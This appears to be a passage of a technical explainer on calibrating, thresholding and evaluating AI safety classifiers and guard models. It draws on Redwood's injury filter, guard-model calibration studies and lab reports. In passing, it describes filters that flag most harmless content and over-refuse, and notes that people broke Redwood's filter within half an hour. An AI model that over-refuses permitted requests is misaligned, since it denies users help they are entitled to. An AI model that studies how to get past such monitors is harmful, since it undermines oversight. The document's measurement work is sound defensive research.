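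The formula assumes that the proportions of harmful and harmless examples may change between training and use, but that the examples of each kind look the same. Redwood's keyword searches break this assumption because they selected violent scenes. Many of the harmless training snippets were probably near misses from sword fights, while most harmless snippets in ordinary fiction don't resemble these and would score close to zero. Ordinary use would then produce fewer harmless snippets at 0.10 than the formula predicts, so the true chance of injury at that score could be above 0.5 per cent. Injuries that the searches rarely found could score far too low. The formula gives a reasonable first estimate, but the team still has to check it by labelling a random sample from ordinary use.

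Some guard models have a base rate built in even without upsampling. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) presents LLaDA-Guard, which masks parts of a text and compares how well it can reconstruct them given that the text is safe and given that it is unsafe. Lek and colleagues trained it on equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples, and they convert the comparison into a probability by assuming that safe and unsafe texts are equally common. If only 1 per cent of a chatbot's traffic is unsafe, a text that scores 0.5 has a 1 per cent chance of being unsafe. Lek and colleagues use 0.5 as their cut-off because, they say, developers often don't know the real proportion.

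### Other reasons why scores go wrong

Fine-tuning can make a classifier overconfident. Once it classifies the training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training loss by moving their scores closer to 0 or 1. On new examples it makes more mistakes, but the scores stay extreme. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose language models as moderators and found that all six were overconfident. The worst, Llama-3.1-8B, flagged 85 per cent of harmless content, usually with high confidence.

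Forcing a yes-or-no answer on doubtful examples also pushes scores towards the extremes. If six labellers in ten would flag a joke and the team stores only the majority label, the classifier learns to score the joke as high as a clear death threat. Redwood's decision to count "Unsure" labels as injuries in training probably raised scores for the same reason, though Redwood intended this.

A third cause is a change in the inputs. Attackers write prompts that differ from ordinary ones, and chatbots have different styles. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, measured guard models on ten chatbots' replies to attacks. One guard, HarmBench-Mistral, had an ECE of 3.0 per cent on replies from Qwen and 30.1 per cent on replies from Solar. Each chatbot supplied only part of the dataset, so some of this variation may be chance.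 Even so, an operator who replaces the chatbot may need to recalibrate the guard.

Guard models add a problem of their own, because many of them have no separate output for the probability of harm. They answer with a word such as "safe" or "unsafe", and researchers calculate the score from the probabilities of the two words:

score = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

If a guard gives "unsafe" a probability of 1 per cent and "safe" 2 per cent, with the other 97 per cent spread over unrelated words, its score is 0.33. The score would be the same if the probabilities were 33 and 67 per cent. The calculation leaves out the other words, so the score doesn't show that the guard would most likely have output an unrelated word in the first case.

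The choice between two words can also depend on things unrelated to harm. Liu and colleagues gave six guard models a prompt consisting of a single space. The probability of "safe" ranged from 29.4 per cent for one version of Aegis-Guard to 99.5 per cent for WildGuard. Hu asked models to answer (A) to flag a text and (B) to pass it, then swapped the letters. On a test of moral judgements, Gemma-2-9B missed 6 per cent of the immoral actions before the swap and 46 per cent after it.

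A score meant to rate a chatbot's reply sometimes reflects the safety of the prompt instead. Liu and colleagues replaced chatbots' replies with a blank and used Llama Guard 3 to rate the blank as a reply. The average probability of "safe" was 62.9 per cent after a safe prompt and 16.4 per cent after an unsafe one. Lek and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models by attaching the same harmless reply to a safe prompt and to an unsafe one. With the unsafe prompt, Qwen3Guard's average score for the reply rose by 0.39 and WildGuard's by 0.29. Scores from ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which use separate instructions for judging prompts and replies, barely changed.

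### Measurements of guard models since 2024

Liu and colleagues carried out the first broad study of calibration in guard models, testing nine guards on twelve datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4 per cent on prompts, from WildGuard, and 11.4 per cent on replies, from MD-Judge. The researchers note that an ECE above 10 per cent usually counts as poor. On prompts written to get past a chatbot's safeguards, WildGuard usually chose the right answer, with an F1 score of 92.8 per cent, but its ECE was 34.9 per cent, so its confidence was a poor guide to how often it was right.

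All of those models are now old. Lek and colleagues tested 13 guards, including newer ones, on seven benchmarks. The table shows six of the guards. The last column gives the area under the precision-recall curve, out of 100, which measures how well a guard ranks harmful examples above harmless ones.

| Guard | Average ECE | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.8% | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.5% | 87.3 |
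| WildGuard 7B | 10.9% | 92.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.7% | 84.1 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.8% | 94.1 |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 25.8% | 81.4 |

Qwen3Guard ranked examples best, but several other guards were better calibrated. Its ECE also varied from 3.2 per cent on one benchmark to 26.9 per cent on another, so the average is a poor guide to its calibration on new traffic. Llama Guard 4's ECE was unremarkable, but its negative log-likelihood was more than twice that of any other guard. It probably made some mistakes with extreme confidence, which ECE hardly penalises. LLaDA-Guard is the researchers' own model, and its lead over Llama Guard 3 is small.

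ECE figures can be reliably compared only within one study. Liu and colleagues measured an ECE of 32.3 per cent for Llama Guard 3 on the BeaverTails dataset, while Lek and colleagues measured 26.6 per cent for what appears to be the same model and dataset. For WildGuard on the same dataset, the figures are 23.2 and 12.7 per cent. Differences in the instructions, the choice of examples or the binning could all contribute to these gaps, so the lower figures aren't reliable evidence of progress since 2024.

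Training can improve calibration without being designed for it. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) presents a method for making guard models less sensitive to rewording that preserves meaning, and reports that it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of Llama Guard models by 35 to 40 per cent on BeaverTails. The larger model's ECE was still about 23 per cent afterwards.

Hu's study shows the risk of choosing a moderator by its expected calibration error (ECE). Hu tested general models and dedicated guards on the same 1,400 or so examples, about half of them harmful. Among the five models in the main ranking, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, at 12.7 per cent, but it missed 54 per cent of the harmful content. Its calibration error was 6 per cent on harmless examples and 31 per cent on harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B flagged almost everything, and its calibration error was 73 per cent on harmless examples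 and 3 per cent on harmful ones. The dedicated guards were better calibrated on average than the general models, but two of the four missed more than a third of the harmful examples.

Good calibration on a balanced benchmark also doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test where half the examples are harmful, and an operator uses it on traffic where 1 per cent of messages are. By the base-rate formula, a score of 0.9 then means an 8 per cent chance of harm. Most of the figures above come from benchmarks with far more harmful content than a chatbot normally receives, so an operator can use them to help compare guards, but not to work out what a score of 0.9 means on a particular service.

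### Guards that reason before they answer

Some newer guards write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. This can leave very little uncertainty in the score, because the reasoning has already determined which verdict word comes next.

*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) found that 99.8 per cent of one reasoning guard's scores were practically 0 or 1. Na's own guard, which reads the request, reply and any image once and returns only a score, had an expected calibration error of 4.3 per cent. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), an earlier comparison of text guards, set the thresholds so that each guard flagged 1 per cent of harmless examples. A small classifier without reasoning caught 44.8 per cent of the harmful examples, and a reasoning guard caught 10.1 per cent.

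Recalibration can't close that gap. If a thousand examples all score 0.999, any formula that adjusts the score will give them all the same new score, and the operator can't separate the more dangerous ones from the rest. Running the guard several times and counting the verdicts wouldn't reveal much uncertainty either. When Na had the first reasoning guard regenerate its reasoning, only 2.5 per cent of its verdicts on text changed, so the count would nearly always be unanimous.

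Hu obtained a more favourable result for reasoning. A version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on another model's reasoning had an expected calibration error of 10.9 per cent, compared with 36.8 per cent for the ordinary version, and it flagged far fewer harmless examples. However, the reasoning version was a general model rather than a guard, and Hu ran it only once. Na compared two purpose-built reasoning guards with guards of his own design, and notes that the result at 1 per cent false alarms depends on how one extracts a score from the reasoning guard. The studies suggest that an operator who needs graded scores should check how a reasoning guard's scores are distributed before adopting it, but they don't show that reasoning always harms calibration.

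### Recalibrating a trained classifier

A team can adjust scores after training without changing the classifier. The standard methods are easiest to compare using a score's log-odds, z, which is the natural logarithm of its odds. A score of 0.5 has a z of 0, a score of 0.99 has a z of about 4.6, and a score of 0.01 has a z of about −4.6.

| Method | Adjustment | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
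| Temperature scaling | z ÷ T | Some labelled examples | Can't correct a shift towards one answer |
| Platt scaling | a × z + b | Labelled examples, with enough harmful ones | Assumes a straight-line relationship in log-odds |
| Isotonic regression | A rising series of steps | Many labelled examples | Overfits small samples and creates ties |
| Contextual calibration | z − z for a blank input | No labels | A blank input may be a poor guide to bias |

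Temperature scaling divides every z by the same number, T, which the team chooses to minimise negative log-likelihood on labelled examples. With T = 3, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.82 and a score of 0.01 becomes 0.18. A score of 0.5 stays at 0.5, so decisions made at that cut-off don't change. The order of the examples doesn't change either. Temperature scaling works well against simple overconfidence, but it can't correct for a changed base rate, because that correction requires adding the same amount to every z. In the Redwood illustration that amount is −3.1, which would turn a score of 0.5 into 0.042.

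Platt scaling can do both, because it fits a slope, a, and a shift, b, by logistic regression on labelled examples. Temperature scaling is the special case where b is 0, and the base-rate correction is the case where a is 1. If the labelled examples come from ordinary use, the fitted shift already includes the change in base rate. But with only a handful of harmful examples, the estimate of b will be very uncertain. Platt scaling also fails when the classifier is overconfident in one range of scores and underconfident in another, because a straight line can't correct both.

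Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of harm. It sorts the labelled examples by score, finds places where the share of harmful examples falls as the score rises, and averages neighbouring groups until the share no longer falls. If 5 per cent of one group is harmful and only 3 per cent of the next, equally large group is, both get 4 per cent. The method needs a lot of data because it assumes so little, and it gives the same probability to some examples that the original scores distinguished. It can also underestimate rare harms. If none of the 5,000 lowest-scoring examples is harmful, it gives them all a chance of exactly zero, although the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.06 per cent, or 600 harmful messages in a million.

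Contextual calibration tries to correct a guard's scores without using labels. The team gives the guard an input with no content, such as a space, and treats any preference for "safe" or "unsafe" as bias to remove from every other score. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this gave the best average ECE on prompts for most guards, but it badly damaged WildGuard's scores. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5 per cent probability of being safe, which isn't necessarily bias, because a blank prompt really is safe. Removing that preference multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by about 200, so an "unsafe" score of 0.01 becomes about 0.67. WildGuard's ECE rose from 33.8 to 58.7 per cent on OpenAI's moderation dataset, but fell almost to zero on two sets of harmful requests, where calling everything unsafe is correct.

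Batch calibration, which Liu and colleagues also tested, uses the guard's average answer on a batch of unlabelled examples in place of its answer to a blank input. It corrects a high or low average as bias even when the average reflects the true share of unsafe examples. On the same two sets of harmful requests, it raised Llama Guard 3's ECE from 7.6 to 24.9 per cent on one and from 8.8 to 23.3 per cent on the other, presumably because it treated the guard's many correct "unsafe" answers as bias.

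Where the labelled examples come from can matter more than the choice of method. Hu fitted a temperature on half of the pooled benchmark examples and tested it on the other half, which cut each general model's ECE to between a sixth and about a third of its earlier value. Liu and colleagues fitted a temperature on one small dataset and applied it to the others. WildGuard's ECE on prompts fell only from 14.4 to 14.0 per cent, and MD-Judge's ECE on replies rose from 11.4 to 14.5 per cent. The studies used different models, so the comparison isn't exact, but a team should still be cautious about using a temperature fitted on a public benchmark.

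Temperature scaling can improve a classifier's calibration without making its decisions more accurate. Llama-3.1-8B needed a temperature of 9, which turns a score of 0.999 into about 0.68. Its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 36.8 to 11.8 per cent, but it still flagged 85 per cent of the harmless content, though with less confidence.

Very low scores are the hardest to check. If 0.2 per cent of the examples that score 0.002 are harmful, a team must label about 5,000 of them to expect ten harmful ones. If the labellers also wrongly mark 0.5 per cent of harmless examples as harmful, the observed rate will be about 0.7 per cent, more than three times the true rate, and the team will raise scores that were already correct.

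### Calibration when labellers disagree

The definition of calibration so far has assumed that each example is either harmful or not. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) argues that measuring calibration against the majority label makes little sense when people legitimately disagree.

Suppose 60 per cent of people would flag each of a thousand crude jokes, and a classifier gives every joke a score of 0.6. That score seems to describe opinion accurately, but the share of jokes labelled harmful in the test depends on how many people label each one.

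| Labels per joke, majority decides | Jokes labelled harmful |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 65% |
| 9 | 73% |
| Very many | Nearly 100% |

The classifier looks perfectly calibrated when each joke has a single label, but its ECE is about 40 per cent when it is tested against the majority of very many labels. A classifier that scored every joke at 1 would then look better. Collecting more labels normally makes a test more reliable, but here it would favour scores that hide the disagreement. Recalibrating on the majority labels would then move the scores further from what people think.

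Baan and colleagues propose comparing the classifier's output with the spread of human answers on each example. They measure how far the predicted shares are from the actual ones, whether both rank the answers in the same order, and whether the classifier is as uncertain as the people are. Their dataset had 100 human judgments per example, on a task unrelated to safety. Few safety datasets have that many labels per example, and with only three, a team can't tell 60 per cent agreement from 80 per cent.

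Their objection is strongest for descriptive labels, such as the ratings in DICES or the percentages behind Bielik Guard. It is weaker for prescriptive labels like Redwood's, because a team that enforces a rule can reasonably want to know how likely a careful auditor would be to find a violation.

A score can also be the probability of something that hasn't happened yet. *ProbGuard* (2026) presents a guard that reads only the first few tokens (words or parts of words) of a chatbot's reply and estimates the risk that the reply will become unsafe. Its developers compare these estimates with target probabilities derived from language models' output distributions. A risk of 0.3 from this guard expresses uncertainty about what the chatbot will write next, even though labellers might agree completely about the finished reply.

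### When calibration matters

Many systems work well with badly calibrated scores. If an operator sets a threshold so that the classifier flags 0.1 per cent of traffic, only the ranking of the messages matters. Halving every score would halve the threshold too, and the system would flag the same messages. Redwood based its thresholds on story quality, so its filter worked the same whether a score of 0.002 meant a chance of 0.2 per cent or 0.009 per cent.

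Calibration matters when an operator uses the scores as quantities, for example to estimate what share of a service's messages are harmful. If the scores are calibrated, their average equals this base rate, so the operator can estimate it without labelling every message. In the three-bin example, the average score is 0.16, but only 9.6 per cent of the examples are harmful. An operator who relied on these scores would report 160 harmful messages per thousand instead of 96. If an earlier classifier had been better calibrated, the operator might also wrongly conclude that harm had increased.

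Calibration also matters when an operator applies one threshold to several languages, kinds of harm or successive versions of a classifier, because the same score must mean the same risk in each. Even small changes to the training data can change the risk a score represents. Redwood's adversarial examples raised the share of injurious snippets in training from 10 to about 13 per cent. With fivefold upsampling and the same base-rate formula, the chance of injury at a score of 0.10 would fall from 0.5 per cent to about 0.4 per cent. Redwood avoided the problem by choosing a separate threshold for each version.

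An operator needs only a good ranking to send reviewers the 500 highest-scoring harassment reports. But the scores must be calibrated, so that about 60% of reports scored 0.6 are real, if the operator wants to predict how many of the 500 will be real or decide whether a harassment report scored 0.6 should come before a self-harm report scored 0.5.

Operators may also send people the cases where the classifier is least confident and automate the rest. How well this works depends on whether the classifier is less confident when it is wrong, which is again a matter of ranking. When Hu removed the least confident half of the examples, Gemma-2-9B's error rate on the remainder fell from 17.3 to 8.4 per cent. OLMo's fell only from 32.2 to 24.7 per cent, despite its lower ECE. The error rate of Na's guard for text and images fell further, from 17.2 to 5.5 per cent. Few operators could afford to have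 people read half their traffic, however, and when Hu removed a more realistic fifth, Gemma's error rate fell only to 12.6 per cent.

Hu also asked the models to rate their confidence from 1 to 10. For all six, these ratings were better calibrated than the confidence figures calculated from answer probabilities, but worse at separating correct decisions from mistakes. An operator choosing cases for review should therefore prefer the calculated figures, even though their ECE is higher.

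*Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) tested confidence on moderation decisions from six online communities. For one model, Jev, a correct decision had higher confidence than a wrong one about 61 to 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Supplying precedents brought Jev's average confidence closer to its accuracy, cutting the gap from 12.2 to 5.4 points in one comparison. For another model, Laya, confidence often failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and the researchers conclude that Laya's confidence isn't a reliable way to decide which cases to automate. Temperature scaling wouldn't help, because it would still rank the cases in the same order.

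## Setting the threshold and measuring what gets through

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. When harm is rare, false alarms usually outnumber real catches even at a sensible setting. Suppose 0.1 per cent of messages are harmful, and the classifier has 95 per cent recall and a 1 per cent false alarm rate. Of 100,000 messages, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of the 1,094 flagged messages are harmful.

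An operator who sends flagged messages to reviewers may accept this, since they read about 12 messages for each harmful one. An operator who blocks flagged messages turns away ten innocent people for every harmful message stopped. In the same hypothetical service, other thresholds might give these results:

| Threshold | Misses | False alarms | Share of flagged messages that are harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
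| Low | 1 | 5,000 | 2% |
| Middle | 5 | 999 | 9% |
| High | 30 | 100 | 41% |

If the scores are calibrated, the best threshold depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If that ratio is R, an example is worth flagging when its score is above 1 / (1 + R), which is 0.1 when R is 9 and 0.002 when R is 499. Few operators can put a number on R, and many classifiers' scores are uncalibrated, so trying several thresholds on labelled examples and comparing the errors is often more practical.

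*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, recommends weighing these errors with F1, precision, recall and AUC-ROC. AUC-ROC is the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one. Because it measures only ranking, it is the same at every threshold and can't help anyone choose one. F1 can, but it gives equal weight to misses and false alarms, which operators rarely consider equally bad.

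Error rates also have to be counted at the threshold in use. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) rechecked reported results for classifiers that use text similarity to protect AI agents. One had a reported false alarm rate of 50 per cent at a threshold of 0.5, but direct counting gave 23 false alarms in 1,500 harmless examples, or 1.5 per cent. The software had estimated the rate from a straight line between the two nearest thresholds it had measured. The classifier applied a single cut-off to one measurement, so it could give only two scores, and the line probably ran from a false alarm rate of 100 per cent to one of 1.5 per cent.

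### How Redwood chose its threshold

Redwood wanted its story filter to be as strict as possible without making the stories noticeably worse. Ziegler and colleagues sampled completions without a filter and had contractors compare them in pairs. The contractors chose the better completion or declared a tie, which counted as half a win.

The researchers could then simulate any threshold using the same judgements. To test 0.002, for example, they kept only the completions that scored below it and calculated how often those had won. A preference rate of 50 per cent would mean that the filter did no damage. If none of a prompt's completions passed, they counted that prompt as a loss for the filter.

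Prompts from violent scenes needed more comparisons, because few of their completions would score low enough to pass. If 5 per cent of a prompt's completions pass, a team needs to sample about 45 for a 90 per cent chance of getting at least one that passes. The researchers used this calculation to set the number of pairs for each prompt, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 100.

For each classifier, they chose the lowest threshold at which the lower end of the preference rate's 95 per cent confidence interval stayed above 48 per cent. They then checked the result by filtering new completions for 5,000 prompts and having people compare them with unfiltered ones.

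| Classifier | Threshold | Preference rate | Missed injuries | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 0.0017 | 49.3% | 2 of 2,447 | 25.5% |
| After the manual round | 0.0021 | 49.6% | 3 of 2,447 | 27.0% |
| After the paraphrases | 0.0017 | 49.2% | 2 of 2,447 | 27.8% |
| After all three rounds | 0.0018 | 49.4% | 2 of 2,447 | 24.5% |

The preference rates are accurate to about 0.7 points either way, so the filters reduced quality only slightly. But most of what they rejected was harmless. In the test set, the final classifier flagged 2,445 injurious snippets and about 23,900 harmless ones, so only 9 per cent of those it flagged contained an injury. One version of the classifier rejected a harmless sentence about a large red button on the back of a truck.

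Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train classifiers for such low thresholds. Under the usual training objective, raising an injurious snippet's score from 0.5 to 1 counts as much as raising it from 0.01 to 0.02. With a threshold of 0.02, only the second change matters. They designed objectives that focused on the threshold, but the resulting classifiers behaved much like the ordinary ones.

### Why an assistant can't be this strict

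Redwood could tolerate rejecting a quarter of harmless sentences because a story can continue in many ways and the model could write another sentence. But someone who asks a chatbot how to dress a burn needs particular information, and every useful answer mentions an injury, so a filter this strict could reject them all.

Occasionally, the filter also rejected all 100 attempts for a story prompt, and the system returned nothing. One of these prompts ended with a character saying "He died in my arms".

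Resampling also takes more computing than the false alarm rate suggests. Redwood's classifiers rejected about 25 per cent of random snippets but 50 to 60 per cent of the completions generated during resampling. This can happen when some prompts need many more attempts than others. Suppose a classifier accepts 80 per cent of completions for nine prompts and 10 per cent for a tenth. If the model writes one completion for each prompt, the classifier rejects 27 per cent of them on average. If the model keeps writing until every prompt has an accepted completion, the tenth prompt alone needs about ten attempts, and the classifier rejects about 53 per cent of all completions. Generating an extra sentence takes little computing, but an extra page of computer code takes more, and a chatbot that displays its reply word by word can't discard a rejected reply without the user noticing.

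Anthropic's experience suggests that an assistant's users will tolerate far fewer false alarms than Redwood's classifier produced. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Constitutional Classifiers* that an early version of the company's filter refused an extra 0.38 per cent of 5,000 randomly chosen conversations, or about 19. Redwood's false alarm rate was more than 60 times as high, but Cunningham and colleagues thought that even Anthropic's rate, together with the computation required, limited the system's practical use.

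Cunningham and colleagues set the first threshold in their two-stage system to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal testing, and the second according to how often it would flag ordinary conversations. Redwood used a single threshold for both purposes, and Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge that much of their filter's reliability came from its strictness. They leave open whether a similarly strict filter would work for open-ended text generation.

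### From missed injuries to failures of the whole system

Two misses in 2,447 injuries is a miss rate of 0.08 per cent. Redwood cared more about how often a sentence that reached the reader would contain an injury. For a system that resamples until something passes, that rate can differ greatly from the share of injuries among the snippets that the final classifier passed, which was two in roughly 73,700, or 2.7 in 100,000.

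In a hypothetical set of 100,000 prompts, 90,000 come from calm scenes and 10,000 from fights. The classifier accepts every calm completion and a tenth of the fight completions. One in 100 of the accepted fight completions contains an injury that the classifier missed, and none of the calm ones do.

| | Test set, one completion per prompt | Working system, resampled until one passes |
|---|---|---|
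| Accepted calm completions | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Accepted fight completions | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Missed injuries among them | 10 | 100 |
| Failures per 100,000 outputs | 11 | 100 |

The classifier rejected most fight completions, so the test set contains few accepted ones. In the working system, each fight prompt still eventually gets an output, so the true failure rate is nine times the naive estimate.

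Ziegler and colleagues corrected for this by giving each accepted snippet a weight:

weight = 1 / (share of completions for that prompt that the classifier accepts)

failure rate = total weight of accepted snippets with an injury / total weight of all accepted snippets

In the example, each fight completion has a weight of 10. The ten missed injuries then count as 100, the accepted snippets count as 100,000, and the estimate is correct. The researchers found the weights for Redwood's test set by generating 100 other completions for each prompt and counting how many the classifier accepted. This took computing time but no extra labels, since they labelled only one completion per prompt.

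The final classifier had an estimated failure rate of 2.2 in 100,000 (95 per cent confidence interval 0 to 5.6). The classifier without adversarial training had an estimated rate of 3.0 in 100,000 (0 to 7.0), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even these wide intervals are probably too narrow. Ziegler and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from their test prompts and seeing how much the estimate varies. These samples can't include a kind of miss that didn't appear in the original test. The researchers warn that they may have overlooked a few misses with large weights.

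One more miss could have raised the estimated failure rate from 2.2 to about 102 in 100,000. The weights of all accepted snippets add up to roughly the number of prompts, about 100,000, so the two misses in the test had a combined weight of about 2.2. A single miss can have a weight of up to 100 if it comes from a prompt whose completions almost never pass. A test is also unlikely to include such a miss, because the classifier accepts only one in 100 completions for that prompt.

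### How many outputs it takes to show that failures are rare

If a system fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent outputs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5 per cent when np is about 3, so a team that finds no failures in n outputs can be 95 per cent confident that the true rate is below about 3/n. To show with that confidence that a system fails less than once in 100,000 outputs, the team would have to label about 300,000 outputs and find no failures. If it found any, it would have to label more.

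| Failures found | Upper limit on the rate | Outputs needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 / n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7 / n | 474,000 |
| 2 | 6.3 / n | 630,000 |
| 3 | 7.8 / n | 775,000 |

Labelling 300,000 outputs twice each would take about 5,000 hours at two labels a minute. At a hypothetical $15 an hour, that costs $75,000 before any vendor's fee. A good system could still fail the test by bad luck. A system with a true failure rate of one in 200,000 outputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of producing 300,000 outputs without a failure.

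The same kind of calculation, ignoring the weights, shows that Redwood's two misses in 73,700 passed snippets are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.3 to 9.8 in 100,000. Showing that one classifier is better than another takes even more data. A team would need about 2.4 million labelled outputs from each system to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a drop from two failures per 100,000 to one.

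These figures assume that the test resembles ordinary use. They don't apply to people trying to break the filter, and Redwood's contractors showed that such people could succeed in under half an hour. Even a low rate can mean many failures. At one failure per 100,000 replies, a service that produces 10 million replies a day would have 100 failures a day.

Smaller tests can mislead even when failures are common. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) requires a safety classifier to catch at least 76.05 per cent of unsafe items and block no more than 6.92 per cent of safe ones. Setting both limits is sensible, because a classifier could meet the first by blocking everything or the second by blocking nothing. In one test, a classifier passed with a recall of 76.4 per cent and a confidence interval from 72.8 to 79.7. In a much smaller test, the result was a fail, with a recall of 72.3 per cent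 (34 of 47 unsafe items) and an interval from 58.2 to 83.1. Two more catches would have changed that result to a pass on recall. Both intervals include the required recall, so neither test establishes whether the classifier meets the standard.

### Wrong labels that look like misses

Labelling more outputs doesn't help if the labels aren't accurate enough. Suppose a filter lets through two injurious outputs in every 100,000, and labellers wrongly mark one harmless output in 10,000 as harmful. A test of 100,000 outputs will produce about ten false findings and two real ones, so the measured failure rate will be about six times the true rate. Even a perfect filter would appear to fail about ten times per 100,000 outputs, and a test of 300,000 would almost certainly find some failures.

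One error in 10,000 is a demanding standard. Redwood's labellers disagreed on 0.4 per cent of the ordinary test snippets, which implies at least one wrong label in about 500. If half of these errors were false reports of injury, a test with one label per snippet would have contained about 100 of them. The strict filter would have rejected many of these doubtful snippets anyway, but if it had passed just a few, they would have outnumbered the real misses.

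Apparent misses are so few that a team can have its best people reread all of them. When Redwood's researchers did this, they found only one clear injury, the death of a character called Alex. The final classifier caught it, and the other three missed it.

The final classifier's two misses were both doubtful cases. One was the remark about how Logan had looked, and the other was a mention of a past life, which implies that somebody once died. Counting only clear injuries, the final classifier missed none and each of the others missed one. A difference of one snippet isn't evidence that adversarial training helped, but the recount shows how much the result depends on borderline labels.

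A team could estimate how many injuries the labellers overlooked by planting known harmful examples among the test items. If labellers recognise only 80 per cent of them, the true failure rate is probably at least a quarter higher than the measured one. The planted examples would need to be as subtle as real misses, which is difficult because the team has few real misses to copy.

### Labelling more of the high-scoring examples

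In a random test, people spend almost all their time on messages that are obviously harmless. A team can instead label a larger share of the high-scoring messages and correct for this afterwards. Each label then gets a weight equal to the number of messages it stands for. This hypothetical test uses 5,000 labels to estimate recall on a million messages, with a threshold of 0.5:

| Score | Messages | Labelled | Weight | Harmful found | Estimated harmful |
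|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 90 | 900 |
| 0.05 to 0.5 | 40,000 | 2,000 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| Below 0.05 | 950,000 | 2,000 | 475 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated recall is 900 out of 1,100, or 82 per cent. Without the weights, it would appear to be 90 per cent. The method found 100 harmful messages, whereas labelling 5,000 messages chosen at random would have found five or six.

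The bottom row makes the recall estimate uncertain. If labellers had found a single harmful message there, it would have counted as 475, and estimated recall would have dropped from 82 to 57 per cent. Even though they found none, by the 3/n rule up to 0.15 per cent of the low-scoring messages could be harmful, which is 1,425 messages, and recall could be as low as 36 per cent. Labelling 20,000 low-scoring messages instead of 2,000, and still finding none, would raise that lower limit to 72 per cent. Concentrating labels on high-scoring messages therefore reduces the number needed to estimate precision much more than the number needed to estimate recall.

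*When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) shows how a reweighted result can depend on very few labels. It studies security rules that people write for coding agents, and uses a classifier to sort the text into three groups. Annotators labelled 60 items from each group, and each item was weighted by 63.18, 12.10 or 2.40, depending on its group. One of the classifier's recall figures was 67 per cent, with an interval from 52 to 87. The published weights and precision imply that this figure came from six missed items in the largest group. Five misses would have given a recall of 71 per cent, and seven would have given 64.

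Berlin and Swanda used a similar method to estimate how often language models disagree when they apply the same definition. For each category of harm, they sampled 200 conversations that their system had flagged and 1,000 that it probably considered harmless. They then reweighted the results by the base rate, which was 0.88 per cent for harassment. At that rate, one disagreement among the 1,000 harmless-looking conversations adds about 1 per 1,000 to the estimate, while one among the flagged conversations adds 0.04 per 1,000.

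For harassing intent, they report that Gemini 3.1 and Opus 4.6 disagreed on 0.7 ± 0.3 conversations per 1,000. A figure below 1 implies that the two models agreed on all 1,000 harmless-looking conversations, but the true disagreement rate among such conversations could still be as high as 3 per 1,000. As at Redwood, the interval came from bootstrapping, which can't account for disagreements missing from the sample.

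### What laboratories report

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports recall in unusual detail. The company wrote prompts intended to produce forbidden images, ran them through its image generator, and measured how many of the resulting violations its prompt and image filters together would have caught. It tested a standard mode and a "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons before it generates an image.

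| Mode | Images | Violations | Caught | Recall | "Safe output" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3,112 | 685 | 658 | 96.1% | 99.1% |
| Thinking | 6,944 | 464 | 406 | 87.5% | 99.2% |

Readers can work out the uncertainty from the counts. The thinking mode produced so few violations at first that OpenAI reran the same prompts to collect more. Repeated images from one prompt probably resemble each other, so the 464 violations contain less information than 464 independent ones would.

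The "safe output" column counts both images that didn't break the rules and violations that the filters caught. The figures for the two modes are almost identical, although the filters missed 12.5 per cent of violations in the thinking mode and 3.9 per cent in the other, because the thinking mode produced fewer violations. An operator who put the same filters on an image generator that produced more violations would need to know the filters' recall.

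Of the 3,112 images from the standard mode, 2,427 broke no rule, but the card doesn't report how many of these the filters would have blocked, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Blocking a harmless image has no effect on the "safe output" figure, so filters that blocked everything would score 100 per cent. A model labelled the images, judging each one ten times, and the accuracy of the recall figures depends on how accurate its judgements were. For dangerous biological content, OpenAI tested its monitor on 772 images and describes recall and precision as "comparable" to those of its text monitors, but gives neither figure.

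OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) covers the company's free moderation service, a successor to the 2022 model. It lists de-identified real use, active learning, expert annotation and synthetic examples as sources of training data, but not how much came from each. It also reports the area under the precision-recall curve for each category in tests from September 2024, which ranged from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content. The service also gives a yes-or-no answer for each category, but the document doesn't include the thresholds behind those answers or the resulting miss and false alarm rates.

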